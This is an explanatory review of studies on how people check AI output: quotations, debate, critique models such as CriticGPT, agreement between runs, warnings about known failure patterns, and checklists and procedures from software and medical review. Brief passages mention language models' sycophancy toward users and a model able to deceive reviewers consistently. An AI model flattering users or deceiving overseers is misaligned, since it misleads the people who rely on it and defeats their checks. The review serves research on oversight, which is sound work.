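In the debate condition, people saw two complete runs of the assistant, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. Their accuracy was 64.9%, the lowest of the ten groups, though not significantly lower than for people without help. Correct verdicts did not improve their accuracy, and wrong verdicts did not clearly reduce it.

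Jain and colleagues think people may have ignored the material. It was twice as long as the next longest display, and nobody had trained the assistant to argue for both sides. The format was also a problem because people saw one run for each verdict whether the sentence was true or false, so the existence of an opposing argument was no evidence of whether the sentence was true. They had to rely on the arguments' content and find the important difference between two long texts.

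In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had somewhat more success with opposing arguments. They gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could question a chatbot whose initial answers were right three times out of four, and half the participants first read its arguments for both possible answers.

When the chatbot's initial answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who had not, though the team hadn't planned this comparison in advance. Overall, those who had read both arguments got 73% of answers right and the others got 69%, which is not a significant difference. Accepting the chatbot's initial answer every time would have given 75%.

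### The combined system and the effect of practice

The DeepMind team then tested how accurate the assistant's verdicts would be when combined with judgments from people who saw the quotations. To get enough judgments of each sentence for a majority vote, the team ran the quotations display again with 264 people. Their majority votes were right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences. With the assistant's own verdicts on the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the votes came from unassisted people and 87.7% for the assistant alone.

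This is complementary performance, but it's less clear how much the quotations contributed. The unassisted votes came from the first round of the study, while the 264 people could include anyone who had taken part since then, so some of them had more practice.

In a later round, people working alone were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. The combined system reached 90.3% with their unassisted votes and 90.5% with votes from people who saw quotations. The quotations made almost no difference when people with similar experience voted with and without them, so practice may explain much of the earlier gain.

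The fullest display, which combined quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered these practised reviewers' accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% when they worked alone to 70.0%. Perhaps they had learned to find good sources themselves and had less to gain from the assistant's searches. A display that helps beginners needs a new test before experienced staff use it.

### When a quotation can count against the claim

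Whether a quotation is differential evidence depends partly on what the system searched for. In the strawberry example, the assistant looked up how much vitamin C an adult needs, and the answer might have been ten times what strawberries provide. Because the figure could have contradicted the claim but didn't, it is some evidence that the claim is true.

Another of the assistant's searches in the same example, "strawberries good source of vitamin C", was weaker because it assumed the answer. The web has pages supporting many false claims, and a search worded this way tends to find them. If a system keeps only the passages that agree with the claim, a reviewer will see supporting quotations whether the claim is true or false. Even authentic quotations may then be little help in judging how likely a fault is.

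The DeepMind assistant searched for contradictions as well as support. This is probably one reason its quotations did no clear harm even when its verdict was wrong. Jain and colleagues point out that a run can reach the wrong verdict even when the passages it found are correct and useful. Someone who sees only the passages can still draw the right conclusion.

The experiment by Kim and colleagues shows that a biased search can return unbiased evidence. To find sources for the wrong answers, the team asked an AI search engine why each wrong answer was correct. The pages it returned were real and mostly accurate, so they could contradict the answer they were supposed to support. In written comments, 45 participants said they had rejected an answer because the sources disagreed with it. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with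 24.2% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

A short quotation selected by the system protects reviewers less than a whole page does, because the system may leave out a sentence that contradicts the quotation, so it helps to show reviewers what the system searched for and what it didn't use. The DeepMind display listed the queries and all the results below the selected quotations.

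Reviewers can also be biased by learning the verdict before they look at the evidence. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues showed each of 106 people GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and asked them to research each question online for about 20 minutes. After the research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what you already believe. But nobody did the research before seeing GPT-4's answer, so the experiment can't show how much the order mattered.

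Half of these people also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. People with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Ten other people, who worked without AI help, were also right 73% of the time.

Neither these questions nor the DeepMind quotations targeted known kinds of mistakes. The DeepMind assistant treated every claim the same way, and nobody first studied which mistakes Gemini tended to make. If Gemini often attached a correct figure to the wrong year, for example, a targeted assistant would look up the year first. The DeepMind study is good evidence for separating information from verdicts, but it doesn't show whether evidence about likely mistakes works better than evidence in general.

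### Critiques that point to a suspected fault

A critique is more specific than a set of quotations. A model picks out part of the output and describes a possible fault in it. The reviewer still has to decide whether the fault is real, but that can be much easier than finding it.

OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to find mistakes in code, is an early example. In one case, ChatGPT had to write a function that opened files only inside the folder "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT quoted this check and pointed out that files in a folder with a similar name would also pass. A programmer can confirm this quickly by trying a name such as "/safedir2".

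In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT mainly on code in which contractors had planted subtle bugs. The contractors described each bug they planted, so they could tell whether a critique had found it. CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help, although these reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece.

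Other contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's. They were also more complete than reviews by people working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's. The contractors often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they probably tended not to catch bugs that CriticGPT had missed.

The team also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one person had rated "flawless", most of which weren't about code. When CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, a second person read both the answer and the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second person agreed that a problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second reviewers rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly.

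The gap between 24% and 6% suggests that critiques can help people decide which approved work to check again. It doesn't measure how much critiques improve reviewers' ability to find faults, because the 24% comes only from answers that CriticGPT had picked out as suspicious, which probably contained more faults to begin with. Some reviewers may also have accepted a false criticism.

Newer models still make false criticisms. In *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 searched 2,500 published AI papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations and faulty proofs. A second pass tried to remove false alarms. The researchers then examined 316 of the remaining flags, from 60 papers, and confirmed 263 as real mistakes. About one flag in six was false. On average, each paper had almost one false alarm and more than four real mistakes.

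The researchers chose papers with at least one flag for a potentially serious mistake, so the share of false flags may differ in other papers. They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and GPT-5 found 60% of these errors. A flag from this checker is therefore strong evidence of a mistake, but a lack of flags is weak evidence that a paper is sound.

A critic finds more when it has specific things to look for. *FLAWS* (2025), a test of how well models find errors in scientific papers, cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws when asked to review a paper but did better when asked to detect errors. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on 783 errors planted in papers. A single request for a review caught 43% of them. Separate requests for each of five kinds of weakness, such as unsound evaluations or incorrect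 mathematics, caught 61% of the errors they targeted. The full system, which combined these results into one review and revised it, caught 64%.

Combining the results also lost some findings. The request to find weaknesses in a paper's significance caught 53% of the errors of that kind, but only 45% appeared in the final review. A reviewer who reads only the final version can't know that the system detected a problem and then dropped it.

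The AAAI conference, a large annual meeting on AI, used this system to review 22,977 submissions. Each paper received one AI review, without a score or recommendation, alongside its human reviews. In a voluntary survey, respondents rated the AI reviews better than human ones at identifying technical errors, but also more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain errors of their own. Among committee members, 47% said the AI review raised concerns that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it missed points that a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. These are opinions, so they don't show whether the committee made better decisions.

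A critique may steer its readers even without a score. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who had read the same AI critique of a paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have drawn the four towards a shared view, but with one paper and four people, the similarity could be a coincidence. Asking reviewers to record their concerns before they read the critique would at least preserve any differences between them.

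### Where several attempts disagree

Language models can give different answers to the same question, and this disagreement is evidence that an answer may be wrong. The DeepMind assistant's confidence was the share of its runs that agreed. Based on the published percentages, about 111 of its roughly 236 wrong judgments were on the 280 doubtful sentences, where agreement was low, compared with about 169 of its 1,682 correct judgments. Low agreement was therefore about 4.7 times as likely when the assistant was wrong as when it was right, which is a useful likelihood ratio.

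But more than half of the wrong judgments, about 125, had higher agreement. Repeating a task can help a reviewer decide which outputs to check first, but high agreement doesn't mean an output is safe to accept without checking.

Showing people the level of agreement as a confidence score worked less well than using that level to choose cases. The DeepMind team explained how to read the score, but when the assistant was wrong, people who saw the score with the verdict still did worse than unassisted people. A reviewer who sees a low score learns that something may be wrong, but not what it is.

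Contradictions in a model's output can be more informative. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people gave the right answer in 72 cases where the chatbot's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they had got the chatbot to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. In another 20, the chatbot supported the right answer after its initial wrong one. Recchia and colleagues warn that this approach would fail with a model whose errors are consistent, or one that is good at deceiving people.

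For agent work, a reviewer could compare the steps of several runs as well as their answers. Suppose one run of the apartment search returns 10 Ferris St and another returns a different address. The addresses alone don't show which run is right. If the display also showed that one run searched Highland Park and the other Detroit, the reviewer could find out by rereading the request.

This only works if the runs differ. If an agent picks Highland Park every time, it will return 10 Ferris St every time, and the agreement between runs will make the wrong answer look more reliable.

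## Telling reviewers where the system usually fails

Anyone who has noticed that an agent tends to search the wrong town can warn reviewers. Researchers have tested such warnings mostly on simple tasks, like naming birds or answering multiple-choice questions, with mixed results. Warnings seem to work best when reviewers can find the right answer without the AI.

### What a behaviour description contains

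The term "behaviour description" comes from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). It refers to a statement of what an AI tends to do across many answers, rather than an explanation of why it gave one. The paper's examples include a spam filter that wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time and a captioning program that often describes mountain climbing as skiing. A developer can write a behaviour description by counting errors on test cases, without knowing what causes them.

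Cabrera and colleagues set three requirements:

- **Actionable:** the description should help people decide whether to override the AI and what to answer instead.
- **Simple:** it should be short and easy to remember. Earlier studies had found that people work better with an AI whose errors are easy to define, and that too much detail about a model makes its errors harder to spot.
- **Significant:** it should cover only failures that are common or serious, because people start to ignore warnings that appear all the time.

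For the apartment search, "the agent has trouble with locations" is simple but hard to act on. "The agent sometimes searches a neighbouring town" is better, because the reviewer knows what to compare and how to correct the error.

### A test with reviews, satellite images and birds

Cabrera and colleagues recruited 225 crowd workers and gave each one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images or naming birds. In each task, 25 people worked without AI, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers with warnings. The researchers excluded 16 people from the analysis, most for failing an attention check.

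The researchers simulated the AI so they could decide where it failed. Each participant judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 95% of the 20 ordinary cases. The other ten came from two groups of five on which the AI was weak, with 40% accuracy in one and 20% in the other. Only these ten came with a warning, which gave the AI's accuracy on that type of case or how often it confused two classes. The researchers told participants that the AI was 90% accurate overall, although it was right on only 73% of these 30 cases.

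The warnings were strong evidence that an answer was wrong. Four of the AI's eight wrong answers fell in the weakest group, but only one of its 22 right answers did, so the warning for that group was 11 times as likely to appear beside a wrong answer as beside a right one.

| Task | Cases with a warning | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the cases with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | Higher with AI and warnings than without AI | No clear difference |
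| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | Higher with AI and warnings than without AI | Warnings helped on the woodpeckers only |

On the hotel reviews, the AI with warnings raised accuracy by somewhere between 6 and 22 percentage points over working without AI. On the bird task, the gain was between 0 and 16 points and only just significant. People labelling satellite images were already right about 90% of the time on their own, so a weaker AI could do little to help them.

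None of the three tasks showed a significant overall difference between the AI with warnings and the AI alone, so the experiment doesn't establish that the warnings raised overall accuracy. Some or all of the gain may have come from the AI's answers.

The woodpecker results are the best evidence for warnings. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people without AI. People who also saw the warning did significantly better than those who saw only the answers. The AI had apparently misled people who could tell the two birds apart, and the warning prevented this. The bird task was also the only one in which the AI with warnings led to complementary performance.

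### What people infer from a missing warning

On the hotel reviews, the only significant gains were on ordinary cases, which had no warning. Cabrera and colleagues conclude that the warnings made people rely more on the AI when no warning appeared, because its errors now seemed limited to predictable cases. This is plausible but not certain. People who saw the AI without warnings also beat unaided people on the ordinary cases, and the paper reports no significant difference on those cases between the two groups that had the AI.

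Greater reliance on the AI made sense in this experiment because the warnings covered seven of its eight mistakes. The AI was wrong in 27% of all 30 cases, but in only 5% of the cases without a warning. If the warnings had covered only the weakest group, that 5% would have been 16%. Real lists of failures are seldom as complete as the list in this experiment, so reviewers need to know that an output without a warning may still be wrong.

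The warnings did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again. People may also need practice to benefit from the warnings. On the hotel reviews, people with and without warnings started with similar accuracy, but only those with warnings got better at working with the AI as they went along. The researchers had not planned this analysis.

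### Doubting an answer without knowing the right one

A reviewer who learns that an answer is probably wrong still has to find a better one. Cabrera and colleagues think this is why the warnings failed on the hotel reviews, where people may not have known whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

Yet those warnings did point to the right answer, because a review could only be truthful or deceptive. If the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answer whenever there was a warning and accepted the rest would have got 26 of the 30 cases right. The AI alone got 22, and participants averaged fewer. Most people evidently did not use the percentages to decide when to reverse the AI's answer.

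The woodpecker warning named the two birds that the AI confused, so people knew which alternative to consider and could look at the photograph again.

Agent tasks seldom have only two possible answers, so knowing that one is probably wrong doesn't identify the right one. A reviewer who knows that 10 Ferris St is probably in the wrong city doesn't yet know which apartment in Detroit is cheapest. But the warning can still be useful, because the reviewer can hold off calling the landlord and run the search again.

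### Teaching the patterns in advance

Showing a warning beside each case requires software that can recognise the type of case. Another approach is to teach reviewers the system's usual failure patterns before they start.

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) used examples to teach people where an AI fails. The simulated AI answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty crowd workers each worked through nine examples. After each one, they saw the right answer, the AI's answer and two related cases, and wrote down a lesson about when to trust the AI. Then, for each of 15 new questions, they chose whether to answer it themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing its answer.

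The taught group scored 58.2 out of 100 and an untaught group scored 57.6, with partial credit for partly correct answers. The comparison was demanding because the untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

Only 25 of the 50 people drew the right lesson, which was that the AI was good or bad at a certain topic. Others wrote lessons that were irrelevant or too broad, such as "AI is good at people". Those who drew the right lesson scored about nine points higher than the rest, but more careful workers may have been better at both drawing the lesson and scoring well.

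Because so many people had missed the pattern, the next study, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), described such patterns in words. A program finds types of cases where people rely on the AI too much or too little, and a language model describes each type, for example as driving on a clear, uncongested highway at night. In the lesson, a person tries a case, learns whether they and the AI were right, and then reads the rule for similar cases. People repeat the lessons for any cases they got wrong.

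The team tested the lessons by asking people whether blurred road photographs contained a traffic light. The AI alone was right 79.0% of the time and people alone 78.5%. People using the AI were right 77.2% of the time without the lessons and 82.6% with them, a significant improvement. Those who had taken the lessons were also faster, at about 6 seconds per photograph instead of 8.

Everyone in this experiment, taught or not, had first read a card that listed the AI's accuracy on several kinds of photograph. With the card alone, people did no better than they or the AI could do separately. One likely reason is that half the card's categories depended on the correct answer. It listed the AI as 62% accurate on photographs with one to four traffic lights and 86% accurate on those with none, but someone who could tell these apart would not need the AI. A useful behaviour description has to refer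 to something the reviewer can see before knowing whether the output is right.

### Tests with language models

Mozannar and colleagues also tried their lessons with GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from elementary mathematics to marketing. The lessons made no difference to accuracy: people using GPT-3.5 were right 75.0% of the time without them and 74.4% with them. A third group had no lessons but saw advice beside the questions on whether to use the AI. They were right 69.8% of the time, although this drop was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

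People working alone answered 52.8% of these questions correctly, and GPT-3.5 answered 72.9% correctly, so people who rightly distrusted the model often had no better answer. Mozannar and colleagues add that GPT-3.5's own explanations sometimes expressed uncertainty, which may already have alerted people to doubtful answers.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues argue in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) that accuracy was the wrong measure, because it depends on both spotting an unreliable answer and being able to replace it. They reused the MMLU questions and the descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses, but asked people only whether they would use the AI for each question. After the lesson, 18 of 20 people were better at predicting when the model would fail.

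This is encouraging, but the participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends. They saw the same questions before and after the lesson, and the study had no comparison group that skipped the lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice.

The average also doesn't show the large losses in some subjects. People's accuracy at predicting failures rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Stringham and colleagues found that people seemed to have applied descriptions to questions that the descriptions didn't fit. A warning attached to the right case, as in the bird experiment, avoids this problem.

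### Why general scepticism is not enough

Teaching people that AI makes mistakes, without teaching them where, has worked less well. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave some high school seniors a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time. The text did not reduce this over-reliance, but it made students ignore more of the correct suggestions.

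Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau ran two experiments in which an AI's advice on classifying shapes grew steadily worse. According to their research centre, TRR 318, urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

Professionals can ignore such warnings too. In a 2023 experiment, consultants at BCG worked on a problem chosen so that GPT-4 would give a convincing wrong answer. They solved it 84% of the time without GPT-4 and only 60–70% of the time with it, according to the newsletter One Useful Thing, whose author worked on the study. BCG reports that even participants warned that GPT-4 might be wrong did not challenge its answers.

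Practice at finding errors can also fail if people learn no pattern from it. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 participants judged hotel reviews in two rounds, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Between rounds, some of them looked for faults in the AI's advice and its highlighted words on eight practice reviews, with feedback after each. Their accuracy then fell from 67% to 63%, and they became less willing to adopt the AI's correct advice. But these changes did not differ significantly from those in a group that judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

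He and colleagues suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses early made people underrate it. The practice cases may have contributed, because the AI was wrong on half of them but on only a fifth of the real ones. Training that shows mostly failures can teach reviewers where to look for errors but mislead them about how often errors occur.

A school workshop with a narrower aim had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils who attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who did not. The pupils learned how language models fail, then practised predicting whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer and checking the answer. Two days later, all the pupils solved science problems using a chatbot and a set of suggested prompts, half of which left out important information. After using an incomplete prompt, pupils from the workshop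 asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. The workshop pupils also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately.

The school assigned whole classes to the workshop instead of randomly assigning individual pupils, and 27 pupils who attended it missed the test. The two groups may therefore have differed in other ways.

Even training aimed at one failure mode may only partly prevent it. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested teaching people about AI and how to prompt it, to counter language models' tendency to agree with users. After the training, the AI's advice copied people's wrong rankings less directly, but their mistakes still affected it.

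### Why not just fix the failures?

Until developers repair a known failure, a warning lets people work with the system as it is. Cabrera and colleagues argue that such repairs are often hard. Practitioners in earlier studies had found that fixing one problem in a model could cause failures elsewhere, and some avoided updates for that reason. A repair may also need new training data that is expensive or difficult to collect, such as speech in a wide range of accents. Language models were still failing basic logical tests that developers had known about for years.

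This reply still holds for failures that persist, but developers now replace their models every few months. A new model may have lost the old weakness and may have new ones. Cabrera and colleagues suggest issuing new descriptions with each update, which means testing every new model.

Stringham and colleagues give an idea of how quickly a list can go out of date. They use two measures to decide whether a failure pattern is worth teaching:

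coverage = wrong answers on this kind of case ÷ all the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers on this kind of case ÷ right answers on this kind of case

The error ratio is the odds that the model gets a given kind of case wrong. A pattern needed a ratio of at least 0.5, meaning the model was wrong on at least a third of such cases. On 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by skill, GPT-3.5 had five patterns that met this minimum, together covering 37.6% of its errors. The later GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2% of its errors. At least four of the five warnings for GPT-3.5 would therefore have been out of date for GPT-4o.

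An outdated warning can do harm. Suppose a new model is right on 95% of the hotel reviews that its predecessor usually got wrong. A reviewer who had learned to reverse the old model's answers on those reviews, and kept doing so, would now be wrong on 95% of them.

Better models may also have fewer failure patterns to warn reviewers about and still not be safe to trust. GPT-4o made almost 89% of its errors on problems outside the one pattern worth teaching, so a reviewer who checked only problems that fit the pattern would have missed most of the errors. Stringham and colleagues grouped the problems only by the school skill each one tested, and grouping them another way might have revealed more patterns.

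## Turning known faults into prompts, checklists and procedures

A reviewer who knows how a system usually fails still has to look for that failure in each output. Instructions for doing so can be more or less specific. For the apartment search, a prompt might be "check the search settings". A checklist would cover each possible fault: Is the city right? Is the student filter on? Are the listings sorted by price? A fault-specific procedure would have the reviewer write down every condition in the request, find the matching setting on the results page, and compare the two.

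A checklist takes longer to write and use than a prompt, and a procedure takes longer still, so each has to catch more faults to justify the extra time. Researchers have tested this mostly in software engineering and medicine. The participants reviewed human-written code or specifications, or diagnosed simulated patients, and none of them checked the work of an AI. What people overlook, and what helps them notice it, probably depends more on the reviewer than on who made the work, so the kinds of help that worked in these studies are more likely to carry over to AI review than the size of the gains.

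### Telling code reviewers to look for security flaws

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of whom reviewed code daily, to review a program change. Its 160 lines of code let people register for a web service and contained two security flaws. After a database error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

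One group of reviewers had no special instructions. Another group learned that the researchers were interested in security problems and read a definition of a vulnerability. Two more groups had the same instruction and a checklist. The general checklist had 22 questions that the team selected from a 78-item list by OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance. The tailored checklist had seven questions, all relevant to this code. Both checklists covered the two flaws, and the software warned people who left questions unanswered.

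| Instructions | People | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with the general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with the tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The paper's own table prints 61% for the last figure, but 28 of 41 is 68%.

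The instruction to look for security problems made a large difference, and neither checklist added a significant gain. Without the instruction, 8 of 33 people (24%) found at least one flaw. In the other three groups together, 84 of 117 people (72%) did, which is three times the share. Braz and colleagues write that the instruction made people eight times more likely to find a flaw, but eight is the ratio of the odds, which were 0.32 (8 to 25) without the instruction and about 2.5 (84 to 33) in the other groups.

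After the review, the researchers revealed the flaws and asked people why they had found or missed them. In the group without instructions, nine people said they had missed the password in the log because they were concentrating on something other than security, including one who had been reading for structure and readability. Three people who missed the use of MD5 said finding such a flaw wasn't part of their job. The instruction removed both obstacles with almost no effort.

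The result for the checklists is less certain. In the paper's statistical model, the tailored checklist's plausible effect on the odds of finding the MD5 flaw ranges from cutting them by more than half to multiplying them by four. Starting from a detection rate of 61%, that means a rate between about 40% and 86%, so the experiment could have missed a useful gain. Some participants also ignored the checklist or read it only after their review.

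Still, more than half the people with a checklist missed the password in the log, even though a question on their list covered it. Of the 76 people with a checklist, 32 called it helpful. One said they went back to the code because of an item on the list and noticed what the program was writing to the log. Others already knew what to look for and had found the flaws before they reached the question.

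The paper doesn't report how many sound parts of the code people marked as faulty, so the instruction may also have led to more false alarms. The experiment also can't show whether people who looked for security flaws missed more ordinary bugs, because the team had tried to remove all other problems from the code. *First Come First Served* (2022) summarises an earlier experiment in which reviewers who saw a comment pointing out one bug did not concentrate on bugs of that type and overlook others. But a comment about one bug directs attention less strongly than an explicit instruction.

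### Giving medical students a list of possible diagnoses

A prompt helps less when people are already trying to consider alternatives but can't think of the right one. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 90 medical students in Berlin. Each student diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. For each patient, the student watched a short video, chose from 30 tests, such as a chest X-ray, and gave a diagnosis.

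The control group gave only a final diagnosis. A second group followed a prompt to write down every diagnosis they considered and then rank them. A third group did the same using a list of 17 possible diagnoses. The list contained the right diagnosis for three of the six patients, and the researchers told the students that the right one might be missing.

| Help | Wrote down the right diagnosis | Final diagnosis right | Confidence (10 to 100) | Time per patient |
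|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not measured | 49% | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Prompt to list alternatives | 69% | 53% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| Prompt and a list with the right diagnosis | 89% | 75% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |
| Prompt and a list without it | 66% | 43% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |

Only the list that contained the right diagnosis changed accuracy significantly. The fall from 49% to 43% and the small gain from the prompt could both be due to chance.

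Students who had only the prompt wrote down about four diagnoses per patient. Kämmer and colleagues note that people in earlier studies considered about as many without a prompt. Telling the students to think of alternatives did not give them any new ones, but the list did. Students with the list did not order more tests or more relevant ones, so the list probably helped because they had the right diagnosis in mind when they interpreted the results.

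In the group with only the prompt, students wrote down the right diagnosis for 69% of patients but chose it for only 53%. For roughly one patient in six, then, they had considered the right diagnosis and picked another. For these patients, the students needed a better way to tell the candidates apart, such as knowing which test result would rule one of them out, rather than a longer list.

Both versions of the list also made students significantly more confident. Students whose list lacked the right diagnosis were about nine points more confident than the control group but no more accurate. A reviewer who has worked through an incomplete checklist may likewise be more confident in an output than the check justifies.

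An incomplete list can still be worth having. If it contains the right diagnosis for a share *p* of patients, the accuracy to expect from these figures is

0.75 × *p* + 0.43 × (1 − *p*)

This is higher than the control group's 0.49 when *p* is above about 19%, and higher than the 0.53 with the prompt alone when *p* is above about 31%. These thresholds are rough, because the figure for lists without the right diagnosis could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.32 to 0.53. They also leave out the extra time and the misplaced confidence. But a list can raise average accuracy without covering every possibility, as long as it covers a fair share of the cases people meet.

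An earlier experiment by Shimizu and colleagues (2013) compared a list of possible diagnoses with a general checklist against biased thinking, the kind that typically tells doctors to pause, reflect and consider alternatives. According to Kämmer and colleagues, the list improved accuracy on difficult cases, but the general checklist did not substantially reduce errors. Kämmer and colleagues found that a good list also helped with easier cases. They cite two later experiments in which similar general methods brought no substantial improvement.

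Much less evidence comes from real clinics. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* (Abimanyi-Ochom, Bohingamu Mudiyanselage and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 26 studies of ways to prevent wrong or late diagnoses in real patients, only nine of which were randomised trials. One study compared checklists for particular symptoms with a general checklist in an emergency department. It reported that the checklists suggested additional diagnoses, but it had a sample of 15 and no random assignment.

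Another study in the same review shows that doctors may not act on a hypothesis even when given one. Emergency patients filled in a questionnaire that screened for mental disorders, and researchers gave the results to the doctors of a randomly chosen half. The questionnaire often indicated a disorder, but the doctors rarely diagnosed or treated one.

### From a type of fault to a procedure

Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili went further and told reviewers how to look for faults. They worked with requirements specifications, which set out what a piece of software must do. Reviewers usually read these documents unaided or with a checklist. The researchers thought that checklist questions were too general and that reviewers had no concrete strategy for answering them.

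They developed their instructions in three stages:

1. They drew up a taxonomy, or classification, of faults. It has four types of missing information, such as a missing function, and four types of bad information, such as an ambiguous or inconsistent statement.
2. They turned the taxonomy into a checklist by adding detailed questions from several industrial checklists to each type.
3. They replaced some of the questions with procedures for answering them, which they called "Scenarios".

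A mode is a state the system can be in, such as cruise control being active or switched off.

| Stage | What the reviewer has to work with |
|---|---|
| Taxonomy | Ambiguous information: something essential to understanding the system's behaviour has no definition or a confusing one |
| Checklist | Does the document specify every change of mode deterministically, so that the same events always lead to the same mode? |
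| Procedure | For each mode, identify all the events that the system monitors. Then look for a sequence of events that would allow a change into two or more different modes |

Suppose a specification for cruise control has two rules on different pages: the system goes into standby when the driver presses the brake, and it starts cruising when the driver presses "resume". A reviewer with the checklist may find each rule clear and answer yes. A reviewer with the procedure writes both events under the same mode and then has to ask what happens if the driver presses both at once. If the specification doesn't cover that case, the reviewer has found a fault.

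The procedure helps because the reviewer has to write things down, which puts the two conflicting rules next to each other. It also leaves a record of how carefully the reviewer looked, because a missing event can be noticed in a written list but not in a ticked checklist question.

The three researchers tested the methods on 48 graduate students in teams of three and published the results in 1995 in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies in a 1998 paper with almost the same title (*Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*).

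Each team reviewed two specifications. One described a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator, and had 24 pages and 42 known faults. The other described a car's cruise control, and had 31 pages and 26 known faults. Nobody had planted these faults. The team members first read alone for up to two hours and then met to agree on a list of faults.

Every reviewer had the taxonomy, and the unaided teams had nothing else. Members of the checklist teams all used the same checklist. Each member of a procedure team used a different procedure, one for inconsistent data types, one for incorrect functions, and one for missing or ambiguous functions.

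The table shows the average share of known faults that the teams found.

| Reviewers and document | Unaided | Checklist | Procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

The procedures did better in every row. Porter and Votta describe the gain as a rise from 35% to 51% for students and from 21% to 38% for professionals. The lower figure in each pair combines unaided teams with checklist teams.

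Students found about as many faults with the checklist as without it, and professionals found significantly fewer with it. But each figure for the professionals is an average of only two inspections, so this is weak evidence that checklists do harm. The rates also leave out false alarms.

Porter and Votta estimate that the procedures addressed only about half of the faults the checklist covered. Even so, in the 1995 paper, reviewers who used a procedure found more of the faults it targeted than other reviewers did, and no fewer of the other faults.

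However, the procedure teams differed in two ways, since they had detailed steps and also divided the work. Three people with the same checklist may spend much of their time finding the same faults. The checklist teams might have closed part of the gap by splitting the checklist between members, but none of them tried this.

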